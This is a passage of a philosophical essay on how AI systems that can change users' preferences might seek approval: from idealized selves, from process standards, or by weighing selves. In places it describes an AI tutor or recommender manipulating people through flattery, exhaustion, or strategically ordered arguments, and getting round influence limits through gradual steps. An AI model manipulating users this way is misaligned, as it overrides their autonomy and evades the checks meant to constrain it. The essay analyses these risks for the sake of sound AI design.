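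In Peter Railton's version, the idealized self advises the actual one. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead.

The difference between judge and adviser matters for education because a fully informed Joan already knows statistics and would have no use for the course. The designer has to ask what she would want for the Joan who hasn't yet learned statistics. Railton's version would also help Ruth more than factual correction would, since a self with unlimited imagination could know what the novice is missing.

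Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would work out what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and would act where the resulting wishes agreed. The proposal idealizes character as well as knowledge. If Walter wishes he were more hospitable, that is a reason to extrapolate him towards tolerance, but a wish to be stricter about keeping apart from his neighbours would be a reason to extrapolate him away from it. His neighbours' wishes would still count, since the proposal extrapolates everyone's.

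### Why the idealized self must replace the actual ones

It may seem that bringing a wiser self into the consultation would make the unanimity rule more reasonable. But under UD an extra self can only bring another veto, as a perfectly informed Alice would. If we add an idealized self θ* to the set Θ, a policy must still satisfy every inequality it had to satisfy before, and one more:

EU_θ*(π) ≥ EU_θ*(π_noop).

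So a wise Omar who approves of exposure therapy does nothing to stop panicking Omar from vetoing it.

To see what happens under each arrangement, suppose Joan is considering three courses, each with the same weekly cost and possible reward as before. For simplicity, only actual Joan and corrected Joan might have a vote.

| Course | Chance of a place, as Joan believes | True chance | Actual Joan votes | Both vote | Corrected Joan votes |
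|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 1 in 10 | 6 in 10 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Interview coaching | 6 in 10 | 1 in 10 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Biology | 6 in 10 | 6 in 10 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

If actual Joan and corrected Joan must both agree, the rule allows only biology. Asking corrected Joan instead of actual Joan allows the statistics course, which actual Joan would have refused, but blocks the interview coaching, which she would have accepted.

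A designer could replace each self with its own corrected version and leave every version with a veto. This deals with objections that depend on false beliefs, but it reduces the number of vetoes only if the correction makes some of the selves agree. Alternatively, the designer could replace all the selves with a single idealized one. Carroll and colleagues call the corresponding objective privileged reward, and their examples include coherent extrapolated volition and the correction of cognitive biases. They see nothing wrong with the objective if the chosen self's scores lead to good behaviour, but they think it is hard to choose such a self in complex settings.

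Yudkowsky wanted it to be easy for extrapolated selves to stop an AI from doing something that people would predictably regret, and much harder for them to make it do something that people cannot yet understand. An idealized self can stop the AI if it is added to the other selves, but it can make the AI act against an actual self's objection only if it replaces that self. The remedy for UD's strictness requires this replacement, so it uses idealized selves in the way Yudkowsky was more cautious about.

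### The Writer's Curse

Carroll and colleagues use the name "the Writer's Curse" for the problem of Derek, who longs to be a poet but will hate being one. The problem draws on *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which Parfit says that when he was young he wanted to be a poet, whether or not he would still want to be one later.

A desire like that can persist however much the person knows. Suppose a designer serves an idealized Derek, who is calm, reasons well and knows exactly how unhappy poetry will make him. In invented numbers, this Derek gives each step of a poet's life 20 points for the work and subtracts 10 for the unhappiness. Doing nothing gets 0. Over ten steps, he expects 100 points from the plan. The poet he becomes gives each step −10, for a total of −100.

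The idealized Derek knows about the misery and thinks the poems are worth it, and further reflection would not reveal a mistake in his view. The actual poet, who has to live the life, disagrees. Carroll and colleagues point out that an AI serving a privileged self may have a reason to turn the person into somebody else, because the life that self values most may change the person who lives it.

A defender could say that a properly idealized Derek would care more about the person he was going to become, as many people would. But how much to sacrifice for one's work is a question of value, and a designer who builds in an answer is no longer extrapolating Derek. If the designer instead idealized the poet and made him the adviser, Derek would probably never write anything. The choice of which Derek to idealize therefore largely determines the result.

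If each Derek keeps a veto and the designer corrects only their beliefs, the poet remains safe. His unhappiness does not depend on an error, so his corrected self would still object. For the same reason, tired Diana would keep her veto over exercise.

### Whether there is one ideal self to ask

Several philosophers have doubted the assumption we have made so far, that a complete enough description of a person such as Derek or Joan would determine how their idealized self would judge. David Velleman objected to Brandt in 1988 that a person can represent the same facts in different ways, none of which is the ideally vivid one. Joan could learn about nursing from a table of salaries and shift lengths or from a film of one night on a ward. Both could be accurate, yet she might want the job after only one of them.

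David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) raised a further problem for accounts on which the idealized self compares whole lives. To compare them properly, the self would have to know what each life is like from the inside. But part of what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community is not knowing any other life, and someone who also knows what a city banker's life is like cannot have that experience. Rosati argued that appreciating a life requires the traits and concerns of a person who could live it, and that these differ too much between lives for one point of view to contain them all.

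Hausman reports a related objection from behavioural economics. Experiments suggest that people often construct their preferences when they have to choose, and that these preferences depend on details such as which option is the default. The economists Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden therefore criticize theories in which a rational agent is trapped inside each fallible human. If Joan has no settled ranking of careers, a designer who claims to have uncovered one may have invented it.

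These objections are much stronger for some decisions than for others. To judge the statistics course, corrected Joan needs only one figure and her existing preferences. She does not need to know what it is like to be a banker or a nun. But someone deciding whether to have a first child may need the kind of knowledge that Sobel and Rosati thought no single evaluator could have.

Even an idealized self with a coherent point of view may depend on the route that led to it. Taylor is a good test case because Taylor is undecided between cooking and teaching and cares about both equally. Suppose an AI predicts what Taylor would want after reading two essays, one in praise of each career, and an essay is most persuasive to a reader who already has some sympathy for the career it praises. In a simple invented model, if c is cooking's share of Taylor's enthusiasm, the cooking essay raises it to c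 + c(1 − c), and the teaching essay raises teaching's share by the same formula.

If Taylor reads the cooking essay first, cooking's share goes from 0.50 to 0.75, and the teaching essay then brings it down to 0.56. In the other order, cooking ends at 0.44. In this model, more reflection makes the two idealized Taylors disagree more. After four rounds of reading the essays in the same order, cooking has a share of 0.90 if its essay always came first and 0.10 if it always came second.

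Real reflection may depend less on the order in which a person reads the essays, and for some people the order may not affect the final result. But an AI that simulates a person's reflection has to pick an order, so it could choose which idealized self results, even if every essay it supplied was good.

Yudkowsky's answer was to act only where the different extrapolations agree. This works for Taylor up to a point, because the future cook and the future teacher both think that staying stuck is worst. The AI may help Taylor out of indecision, but their agreement gives it no basis for recommending one career over the other. Where some idealized selves favour acting and others favour inaction, requiring them to agree brings back the problem that idealizing the selves was meant to solve. Each possible order of reflection produces another self with a veto, and the default stays in place whenever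 they differ.

### Who chooses the idealization

The plain unanimity rule was attractive partly because it seemed to spare designers from deciding which of a person's selves should have authority. Using an idealized self brings that decision back. Carroll and colleagues list the need for a normative choice as a weakness of privileged reward, and warn that counting selves no policy could produce would require more such judgments. Nobody can check the result by asking a self that never exists. The closest real counterparts may be patients who have regained the capacity to decide, and even they do not always approve of what others decided for them.

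Correcting factual beliefs requires the least choice, because anyone can check how many students got a place, but someone still has to choose which facts to include. Somebody decided that Joan should know the success rate of the course and did not mention how many nurses leave the profession. People can also disagree about what counts as a correction. If a developer regards a user's religion as a set of false beliefs, a system that consults the user's corrected self will consult an atheist version of the user. A designer could reduce this danger by correcting only beliefs that the user could check and would agree were relevant, but this would leave many other vetoes in place.

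Yudkowsky tried to leave the choice to the people concerned by saying that the AI should extrapolate their wishes as they would want them extrapolated. That is better than using a developer's preference, but somebody must first decide how the AI should find out what kind of extrapolation those people would want.

Hausman would give up the search for purified preferences and rely on rules of thumb about what is generally good for people, such as saving for retirement. He thinks gentle policies based on these rules can do good even when nobody knows what a particular person truly prefers. For example, a cafeteria that puts healthy food in front will do little harm to those it doesn't help. This is a sensible defence of the cafeteria, but a designer who used such rules to overturn a self's veto would no longer be asking any version of the person for approval.

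### Whether the person has to listen

Suppose the tutor tells Joan that six in ten students get a place, and she does not believe it. She may have good reason, since the company that built the tutor also sells the course. Her corrected self would approve, and the company could truthfully say so. But Joan herself has refused, and it is not clear why the approval of someone who does not exist should count as hers.

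In later work, Rosati proposed that what a person would want under some idealization matters to their good only if the person, thinking clearly in ordinary conditions, would care about what they would want under it. Joan would probably meet this condition. She chooses courses by their results, so she already accepts that a better-informed view of the results is a better view. Walter may not respect the views of a more sympathetic Walter, whom he might regard as having gone soft.

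Yudkowsky used the word "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the present person. Joan's corrected self is close, because one statistic she believed would be enough to explain what that self wants. A self that has reflected for a century may be so distant that its advice sounds mad or repellent to the present person. The greater the distance, the less an appeal to that self differs from overruling the person.

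AI developers have begun to mention users' reflective judgment in their published instructions to models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, sets a standard for people's reliance on them: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". A user who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their own skills.

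That sentence concerns reliance and doesn't give Claude general permission to change people in ways they would later endorse. In effect, it adds a reflective self to the actual one, since reliance a user wants now may still be unacceptable if they would reject it on reflection. Anthropic also wants Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. If Claude disagrees with how a user wants a bug fixed, it may say so but should still try to fix it the user's way.

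OpenAI addressed the question more directly on October 29, 2026, when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't cover. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage on reflection, which tells the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or to a chance to think more carefully. For instance, the model can mention that a user might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. But it should not act as if the user had already made the choice it expects them to make. OpenAI reasons that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants would substitute its own judgment for theirs.

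Under OpenAI's approach, the model can therefore ask a question based on what an idealized user would want, but it cannot overrule the actual user. The revised Spec applies this to a case very like Alice's, in which a user asks the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse and later asks for a chocolate lava cake. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the model should ask a simple question and then place the order if the user confirms the exception. If the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, it should not ask.

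CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's statement that its current models do not yet fully meet these aims. Mowshowitz disagrees with the aim itself because he thinks people should be able to bind themselves more tightly, so that undoing an earlier instruction takes at least considerable effort. Under OpenAI's approach, Alice's assistant would order the fast food because she explicitly tells it to disregard her earlier request. It would check with her first only if she asked for fast food without that instruction.

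## Asking approval only for the process of change

Joan's corrected self could judge the statistics course because Joan already knew what she wanted from it, but many students cannot know in advance what a course will lead them to want or believe. Another remedy is to require the earlier self to approve only of how the person's values change, not of the values the person ends up with.

Suppose Hannah supports the death penalty and is about to spend a year studying ethics with an AI tutor. Each week the tutor will give her the best arguments on both sides of a question, and she will practise writing a defence of the side she rejects. She doesn't want to come to oppose the death penalty, because she thinks its opponents are wrong. But she has no objection to changing her mind through argument and practice, since she would then have learned that she was the one who was wrong. She would object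 if the tutor won her over with flattery.

Hannah can veto the course under the unanimity rule because she dislikes a conviction it might produce, but under process approval she can veto only the methods. Process approval goes further than asking Ruth about her music course as a whole, because Ruth hoped to end up loving string quartets, whereas Hannah hopes not to end up opposing the death penalty.

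### When a value is a person's own

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains that an autonomous person lives by their own reasons and motives, not by ones produced by manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what makes a motive someone's own. Harry Frankfurt's influential 1971 answer concerns how a person's desires fit together. People have first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, and second-order desires about which first-order desires to have. When someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition.

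Frankfurt compares two drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but doesn't want to act on the craving, so when he does, he acts against his own will. Frankfurt calls the other addict a wanton. Rostbøll explains that the wanton has no second-order volitions and doesn't care whether he acts on his craving.

Higher-order desires help describe Hannah's attitude. She can want good arguments to shape her convictions without wanting any particular conviction. She may admit that flattery works on her without approving of its influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics find Frankfurt's idea of identifying with a desire ambiguous, since it could mean acknowledging the desire or approving of it. Approving a process of change requires more than acknowledging that it works.

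Frankfurt's account considers a person's desires at one time, which limits its use as a test of how someone changed. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele imagines two colleagues, Ann and Beth. Ann's own reflection led her to devote her life to philosophy. Beth is easy-going until brainwashers secretly turn her into Ann's psychological twin. Both women now want to live this way and endorse wanting it, so Frankfurt's account treats them alike. Frankfurt accepted such results because he thought it did not matter what had caused a person to identify with a desire.

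On historical accounts of autonomy, whether a person is autonomous with respect to a desire depends partly on what caused it. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes three conditions for such autonomy that John Christman proposed in 1991. First, the person did not resist the desire's development when they paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention. Second, nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains the lack of resistance. Third, the person's reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception. Hannah would meet these conditions if she came to oppose the death penalty through the course. Beth would not, because she would have resisted the brainwashing if she had noticed it.

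Mele points out that Christman's conditions require rationality only in past reflection. A gambler who took up betting fully aware of what he was doing could therefore meet them even if he now can't stop despite thinking he should. Christman told Mele that he wanted to require minimal rationality in the present too. In later work he changed the test so that a value counts as a person's own only if they would not feel alienated from it when looking back on how it developed. This makes the later Hannah the judge, whereas the 1991 conditions rely on Hannah as she is during the change.

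*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (Ammann, 2023) applies the distinction between good and bad histories to AI. Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones, and calls a change legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, whether or not the new values are better.

Three of Ammann's characters come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects he is missing something, so he listens for weeks until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion of jazz until a recommender system repeatedly offers videos about it. Ammann considers Daniel's change largely legitimate and Elsa's largely illegitimate, and finds elements of both in Finley's. Since all three end up loving jazz, the difference must lie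 in how they got there. Ammann explains this difference by how far each person directed the change and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Ammann offers this as a starting point and has yet to test it on parenting and education, where children direct little of what happens to them.

### Conditions on how a change happens

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, proposes more practical conditions for chatbots that adapt to individual users. Users should be able to see what the system has inferred about them, correct or delete it, and start again with an empty profile. The system should also keep showing them views they don't hold, because satisfying their current preferences too well may remove the friction that leads people to reconsider what they want.

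Together, these sources suggest at least five conditions that Hannah could place on her tutor.

| Condition | Source | What the tutor could not do |
|---|---|---|
| The person can see what the system is doing | Gârbacea | Hide an aim of turning her against the death penalty |
| The change works through the person's own judgment | Christman and Mele | Wear her down when she is exhausted |
| The person can slow, stop or redirect the change | Ammann | Keep working on her after she drops the course |
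| The person keeps meeting opposing views | Gârbacea | Set only essays against the death penalty |
| The change stays within limits on size and speed | Kanwal and Tran | Convert her over a weekend |

The conditions can conflict. Hannah might learn in five minutes that her state had executed an innocent man, and reasonably change her mind at once. A tutor who had to strictly limit how quickly her views change would have to withhold this fact or reveal it in stages, and either would violate the requirement of openness.

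The ability to stop can also do harm, because some changes are safe only if the person sees them through. Omar might end up more afraid of flying if he walked out of a therapy session at the height of his panic. When he is calm, he may prefer a session he can't leave for ten minutes, much as some patients sign self-binding directives. The condition would then have to allow people to temporarily give up the ability to stop.

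A rule can require a change to work through someone's own judgment without limiting it to argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics object that accounts of autonomy based on critical reflection make the autonomous person a cold calculator, when people also form values through emotion and relationships. Walter would come to like his neighbours by eating with them, and he might never lose a debate about immigration. This is one reason Hannah's agreement should cover practice as well as argument.

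### Why the basic model expresses approval only indirectly

In a DR-MDP, a reward function R_θ scores only the world and the AI's action, so the only way a self can object to being changed is to give a low score to the action that causes the change.

Sometimes this is enough, as when Hannah gives every act of flattery a low score. But it fails when the same action could change her in different ways. Suppose the tutor assigns an essay against the death penalty by a judge she admires. If she reads it when she is alert, she will follow the argument and find it convincing. If she reads it when she is exhausted, she will agree because the judge is famous. Everything outside her head may be the same in both cases, and then R_θ must give them the same score. The tutor could give a quiz afterwards so that the state of the world reflects some of the difference, but an admirer who had memorized the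 argument might also pass.

Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions score the transitions between reward functions. They think this could better capture whether influence is legitimate, but they do not develop the idea. A simple way to do so would be to add a process score,

C_θ(θ_t, a_t, θ_{t+1}),

for what self θ thinks of the person moving from θ_t to θ_{t+1} when the AI takes action a_t. The subscript still identifies whose opinion the score expresses, so the earlier and later Hannah can disagree about the same move.

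The scores here are invented and are relative to having no tutor. Both Hannahs give the pleasure of the course 4 points. The earlier Hannah gives −20 to the year of campaigning against the death penalty that would follow, and the later Hannah gives it +20.

| When she reads the essay | Basic total, earlier Hannah | Basic total, later Hannah | Process score, earlier Hannah | Process score, later Hannah |
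|---|---|---|---|---|
| When she is alert | −16 | +24 | +1 | +1 |
| When she is exhausted | −16 | +24 | −30 | −30 |

If the designer adds the process scores to the basic totals, the earlier Hannah gives the alert reading −15 and still vetoes it. The remedy helps her learn only if the process scores replace the basic ones. The alert reading then passes and the exhausted reading fails.

Adding the scores would still help Charlie, whose totals left out the anxiety that the AI caused him. He could give the move from calm to anxious a process score low enough to outweigh the extra water. Moves between selves can therefore give people grounds for a veto that the basic model leaves out, and can also remove vetoes based on dislike of the result.

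Replacing the basic scores would take away Hannah's say over ordinary matters such as fees and lost sleep. A designer could keep the scores for those matters and drop only the ones that depend on the disputed conviction, but would then have to separate the two kinds of score.

Comparing process scores with the default also causes problems. If an advertiser would otherwise manipulate Hannah, which she scores at −30, an AI could pass by blocking the advertiser and manipulating her slightly more gently, at −29. Adding up the scores over a year also fails, because 30 alert readings at +1 each would offset one exhausted reading. Requiring every move the AI causes to score at least zero would avoid both problems.

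We must also decide whose process scores count. If every reachable self has a veto, a possible Hannah whom a demagogue has taught to despise argument can block the course, and UD remains almost as strict as before. If only the self about to change must approve each step, a news app can again lead a reader through five increasingly extreme outlooks, with the reader welcoming each one in turn. It is probably better to ask Hannah, before the course begins, about both the whole sequence and each step.

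Nobody could collect all these scores directly. Five switchable traits produce 32 possible selves, which make 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs of starting and ending selves. If all 32 selves judged each pair, the designer would need 32,768 process scores for every action the AI can take. In practice, Hannah would have to give the tutor general standards, such as accepting argument and refusing flattery.

### Kanwal and Tran's five constraints

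Kanwal and Tran propose standards that a designer could apply without asking about every move. Their AI estimates what would improve a person's well-being over time and pursues it, but only through policies that meet five constraints. Kanwal and Tran represent preferences in layers, from short-term wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values, and track the person's beliefs separately.

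| Constraint | What the AI must do | Process or outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Limit the total conflict between the layers of preference | Mainly outcome |
| Reflective endorsement | Leave the final self with little wish that things had gone differently | Outcome, as the final self judges it |
| Bounded influence | Keep preferences close to where they would have been without the AI's policy | The path of the change, but not the method |
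| Epistemic integrity | Avoid making the factual beliefs behind preferences less accurate | Process |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Protect the person's control over their future when it is unclear what they want | Both |

Inner coherence is meant for cases such as a parent who takes on extra work to support a family and then has no time for them. Kanwal and Tran add up the conflict at each step and set a maximum for the total. The designer can choose to give later steps less weight. But a fanatic can be very coherent, and conspiracist Bob has almost no inner conflict if his wants, goals, identity and values all serve the same cause. Hannah may have a lot of conflict halfway through her course, when her arguments have changed but her loyalties haven't. A designer who set the maximum too low would block the unsettled period that often comes with learning.

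Reflective endorsement requires that the self at the end of the period see no readily available alternative as much better than what happened. The later Hannah could use it to object that the tutor had worn her down. Used alone, though, it has the same weakness as asking for approval after a nudge, because Bob, once he had become a conspiracist, would endorse his conversion.

Epistemic integrity would protect Bob better. It requires that the expected factual error in each belief that influences a person's preferences not increase from one step to the next. The AI therefore couldn't show Bob conspiracy theories that would convince him. It also couldn't exaggerate the dangers of dehydration to Charlie, but it could still give an honest nudge to exercise. The constraint therefore separates Bob's case from Diana's, as correcting a person's beliefs does.

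Kanwal and Tran apply this constraint to factual errors, not moral disagreements. They cite their earlier finding that correcting students' inaccurate folk theories changed the students' educational preferences, which suggests that factual beliefs can greatly affect what people want from teaching. But as written, the constraint covers every relevant belief at every step. If Hannah's tutor gave her a simplified account of the courts one week and corrected it the next, the tutor could break the rule, even though Hannah ended up better informed.

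The proposal gives no formula for empowerment under uncertainty. Researchers usually measure empowerment by how strongly a person's actions affect which future states they reach. When the AI is uncertain about someone's preferences, Kanwal and Tran want it to preserve this control, including the person's freedom to develop new beliefs and values. A tutor that is unsure of Hannah's preferences could introduce her to a strict religious order, but it should not steer her into one that forbids further reading.

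Kanwal and Tran call the five constraints meta-preferences, but only reflective endorsement depends directly on the person's own judgment. Designers would have to set the tolerances, and the researchers present the constraints as one possible set of normative choices. For the constraints to reflect Hannah's approval of the process, a designer would have to let her accept, reject or adjust them before the course.

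### How the limits on influence work

Bounded influence compares the AI's policy π with a baseline policy π₀. The baseline may be minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. At each step t, Kanwal and Tran measure the distance d between the expected preferences under the two policies:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]).

The policy has to satisfy both of these limits:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

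Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every step t.

B is a budget for the whole period, and δ_max is the limit for each step. Suppose Hannah's support for the death penalty, measured from 0 to 100, would stay at 80 without the tutor. The designer sets B at 50 and δ_max at 12. Two possible courses would change her support as follows.

| Week | Support, gradual course | Distance from 80 | Support, sudden course | Distance from 80 |
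|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 3 | 80 | 0 |
| 2 | 74 | 6 | 80 | 0 |
| 3 | 71 | 9 | 68 | 12 |
| 4 | 68 | 12 | 68 | 12 |
| 5 | 65 | 15 | 68 | 12 |
| Total | | 45 | | 36 |

Both courses stay within the budget. The gradual one moves Hannah by 3 points a week and fails because her distance from the baseline reaches 15 in the fifth week, while the sudden one moves her by 12 points in a single week and passes. Kanwal and Tran intend the limit for each step to control the speed of change, but the formula limits the distance from the baseline. A cap of 5 points on the change from one week to the next would allow the gradual course and block the sudden one.

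The budget has a similar problem, because a lasting change uses some of it every week. If the sudden course continued and Hannah stayed at 68, the total would reach 60 in the seventh week and exceed the budget. Over a 40-week year, a budget of 50 allows an average distance of only 1.25 points, which would rule out most education that had a lasting effect on her views. By contrast, an AI that moved a voter by 12 points in the week of an election and then let them drift back would use only 12 points of its budget.

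A designer could penalize movement instead of distance. Hannah's lasting change would then receive a 12-point penalty once, and the voter's temporary change would receive 24 points in total, because the voter moves there and back.

Averages can hide influence too. If a tutor had an even chance of raising Hannah's support to 100 or lowering it to 60, her expected support would still be 80, and the measured distance would be zero. Measuring the distance for each outcome and then averaging would give 20 points.

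Even with these repairs, bounded influence can't distinguish argument from flattery, since it measures only how much Hannah changes. It is useful as a safeguard in case the designers have misjudged the AI's methods, but a limit low enough to contain bad influence may also prevent a good argument from having its full effect.

### People who refuse the method

Asking approval only for the process doesn't help when someone rejects the process itself. Walter may refuse both to go to his neighbours' dinners and to discuss them with his assistant. A patient who refuses hospital may want to be well and object only to the treatment. A six-year-old who hates sharing will probably hate lessons in sharing. Each of them can still veto the change, as they could under the unanimity rule.

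A defender can reply that objecting to a method is a better reason for a veto than disliking its result. Hannah could hardly complain that a sound argument had wronged her by changing her mind, but Walter could complain if his assistant kept working on him after he had told it to stop. Letting people decide what others do to their minds may mean leaving Walter's prejudice in place.

If Walter lets the assistant argue with him about his pension and his diet, it can still point out that he makes an exception for his neighbours, and he may then agree to talk. If he continues to refuse, a designer might suspect that he avoids the dinners because he expects to enjoy them, so that his real objection is to the result. Acting on that suspicion would mean overruling Walter based on a theory about his motives, though the theory may be true.

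The reply is less convincing for the child, who has no settled view of teaching methods to respect. Someone else would have to approve the process for her.

### People whom someone has already manipulated

By the time an AI assistant meets Elsa, the cult may have taught her that good people surrender their judgment to its leader. She would then approve of the process that indoctrinated her. Asking for a higher-order judgment doesn't solve this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that manipulation or oppression can taint a person's reflective judgments as much as their ordinary desires.

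The best answer comes from the historical accounts, on which Elsa's approval should not count if drugs and psychological pressure explain it. Christman's conditions exclude such approval because the drugs and pressure inhibit self-reflection. Mele and others also look for influences that bypass a person's capacity to assess and control their own values.

A designer can apply this answer fairly easily to the AI's own influence. Hannah can state her standards before she first uses the tutor, and the company can keep a record of what the tutor does. If the tutor then spends months teaching her to enjoy flattery, it can't rely on her new approval of being flattered. Someone other than Hannah could also use the record to check what happened.

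Process approval is much harder to apply to changes that happened before the AI arrived. The assistant may know of Elsa's past only through Elsa, who describes the cult as the best thing that ever happened to her. Even if the assistant rightly discounts her approval of the cult, she has not approved of any process for leaving it. If she refuses to discuss the matter, requiring process approval preserves the changes the cult made to her, just as the initial-reward objective keeps Bob a conspiracist if he is already one when the AI first meets him.

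### A fair process with a terrible result

Suppose Hannah's course meets every condition. The tutor is open, she reads both sides, she can stop whenever she likes, and her views change slowly. At the end of the year she concludes that nobody owes anything to anyone, and she stops looking after her disabled brother. The earlier Hannah would be appalled by this result, but she approved of the whole process that led to it.

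Philosophers have argued about a similar case, in which someone freely and rationally chooses a life under another person's command. If autonomy depends only on how a person chooses, this choice is autonomous. Some philosophers therefore also require substantive independence, so that such a life doesn't count as autonomous however the person came to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a drawback of this requirement, which is that it limits autonomy to people whose way of life is acceptable under some theory.

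A defender of process approval can say that the test was meant to settle whether the tutor may influence Hannah, not whether the result is good. Human teachers also sometimes produce terrible results by fair means. The designer can add a minimum standard for outcomes to the test. For example, Hannah must remain able to change her mind again, and the AI must not foreseeably lead her to do serious harm. This resembles what philosophers call a weakly substantive view, which relies only on values that reasonable people could share. The designer would still be judging outcomes, but would not have to decide whether the death penalty is right.

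An AI that can predict the result creates a further difficulty. Both of Taylor's essays were good, but their order determined which career Taylor preferred. A tutor that could predict the effect of every fair argument could similarly choose Hannah's final convictions by choosing what she read first, and each step would look acceptable. It would help if the tutor were open about its aims, and if it let Hannah choose the order or chose it at random.

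Process approval also forbids some good results. In an example that Mele published in 2019, a father named Paul tires of his selfish ways, comes to value his relationship with his daughter, and takes out a loan for her first year at college, but he acquired these values in a way that bypassed his control over his own mind. The test would have forbidden the change even though he and his daughter may both be glad of it. Ammann accepts that some good changes will be lost in this way. She would generally rule out pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, because giving up on legitimacy could lead to something much worse. That is a reasonable judgment about the risks, but it means that people would suffer in wars that the button would have stopped.

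### Who approves the standards

Hannah's parents and teachers taught her to respect argument long before she could agree to be taught. If her approval counts only when she came to it by a process she approved of, we have to ask how she came to approve of that process, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this regress among the main objections to accounts based on higher-order endorsement.

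Most replies add conditions on how a person reflects, so that no further approval is needed. If nobody drugged Hannah, deceived her or punished her for doubting, we can accept her approval of argument without asking her to approve of her upbringing. The regress then stops at facts about her history, but someone has to decide which facts matter. A parent's praise for a clever answer and a cult leader's praise for obedience both shape a child's standards, and a designer can't determine by measurement where to draw the line between them.

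Hannah can also examine her standards by using them. She can ask for arguments against relying on argument, and stop relying on it if they persuade her. This is circular, but it still gives her more reason to trust her method than the cult's, which survives only because nobody is allowed to question it.

For decisions that designers can't avoid, Gârbacea suggests open deliberation and procedures for contesting the outcome, and compares this with the way legal systems make rules for people whose values differ. Not everyone would approve of the resulting standards, but people are more likely to agree on a procedure than on the values themselves. People who will never agree about the death penalty may still agree that a tutor shouldn't settle Hannah's view of it by pressuring her when she is exhausted.

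## Weighing selves instead of giving each a veto

If an AI consults an idealized self, or asks Hannah only about the tutor's methods, one refusal can still block a change. Weighted aggregation removes this veto. The AI multiplies each self's evaluation by a weight and adds the results, so a large gain for energized Diana can outweigh a smaller loss for tired Diana. But someone has to choose the weights and explain how the two Dianas' evaluations can be added together.

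### Local and global utilities

Pettigrew worked out a theory of this kind in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), a book about how people should make decisions that will change what they value. He distinguishes between local and global utilities. A local utility function records what one self values at one time. A global utility function is what the person should use to make decisions, and it is a weighted average of the local utilities of their past, present and possible future selves:

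G(x) = α₁L₁(x) + α₂L₂(x) + … + αₙLₙ(x).

Here Lᵢ(x) is the local utility that self i gives to option x, and αᵢ is that self's weight. The weights add up to 1. A person who gives all the weight to their present self decides only by what they value now.

People can set these weights differently at different times, so each self has its own global utilities. In Pettigrew's revised before-and-after test, the earlier and later selves must still both approve of a nudge, but each judges it by global utilities. This makes the test easier to pass. Suppose the child-free Pettigrew prefers life without a child by 4 points, and the parent he would become prefers having adopted by 12. Judged by local utilities, the child-free self refuses the nudge. If he gives the parent a weight of a, his global preference for adopting is

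12a − 4(1 − a) = 16a − 4,

which is positive when a is above 0.25. The parent also approves if he gives himself more than 0.25. The nudge can therefore pass even if the child-free self keeps 70 percent of the weight for himself.

The revised test also protects people less. Even if the government used emotional blackmail, the parent's 12 points would count in full, and the child-free self would object only if his dislike of the method outweighed them. Pettigrew could assign zero weight to selves that manipulation had produced, but he would then need to say which changes count as manipulation.

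Pettigrew argues that people owe some weight to past selves whose sacrifices benefited them. A surgeon who enjoys her career, for example, might owe something to her younger self, who gave up her twenties for it. Another approach starts from Parfit's view that psychological connections between selves come in degrees, and gives less weight to selves who are less like the present one. This would protect Bob, since natural Bob has little in common with the conspiracist. But it would give little weight to a later self who had outgrown a deep prejudice, and an AI could get around it by changing a person in small steps, so that each self closely resembled the one before.

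Pettigrew's theory is about people making their own decisions. Diana uses her own judgment if she decides to give more weight to how she will feel after exercise, but a trainer who assigns that weight for her may be overruling her.

### How much weight energized Diana needs

Each nudge costs tired Diana 110 points and gives energized Diana 200. If energized Diana has a weight of w and tired Diana has the rest, nudging raises the weighted total when

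200w > 110(1 − w).

This is true when w is above 110/310, or about 0.35, so a trainer that weighs the two Dianas equally will nudge her. Pettigrew's revised test has the same threshold. Whether tired or energized, Diana approves of the nudges if she gives her energized self more than about 0.35 of the weight.

Every nudge changes the total by the same amount, so the trainer nudges at every step if w is 0.36 and never nudges if w is 0.35. A small error in the weight can therefore change Diana's whole week. In practice, a tenth nudge would probably do her less good than the first, and a trainer that accounted for this might nudge for some steps and then stop.

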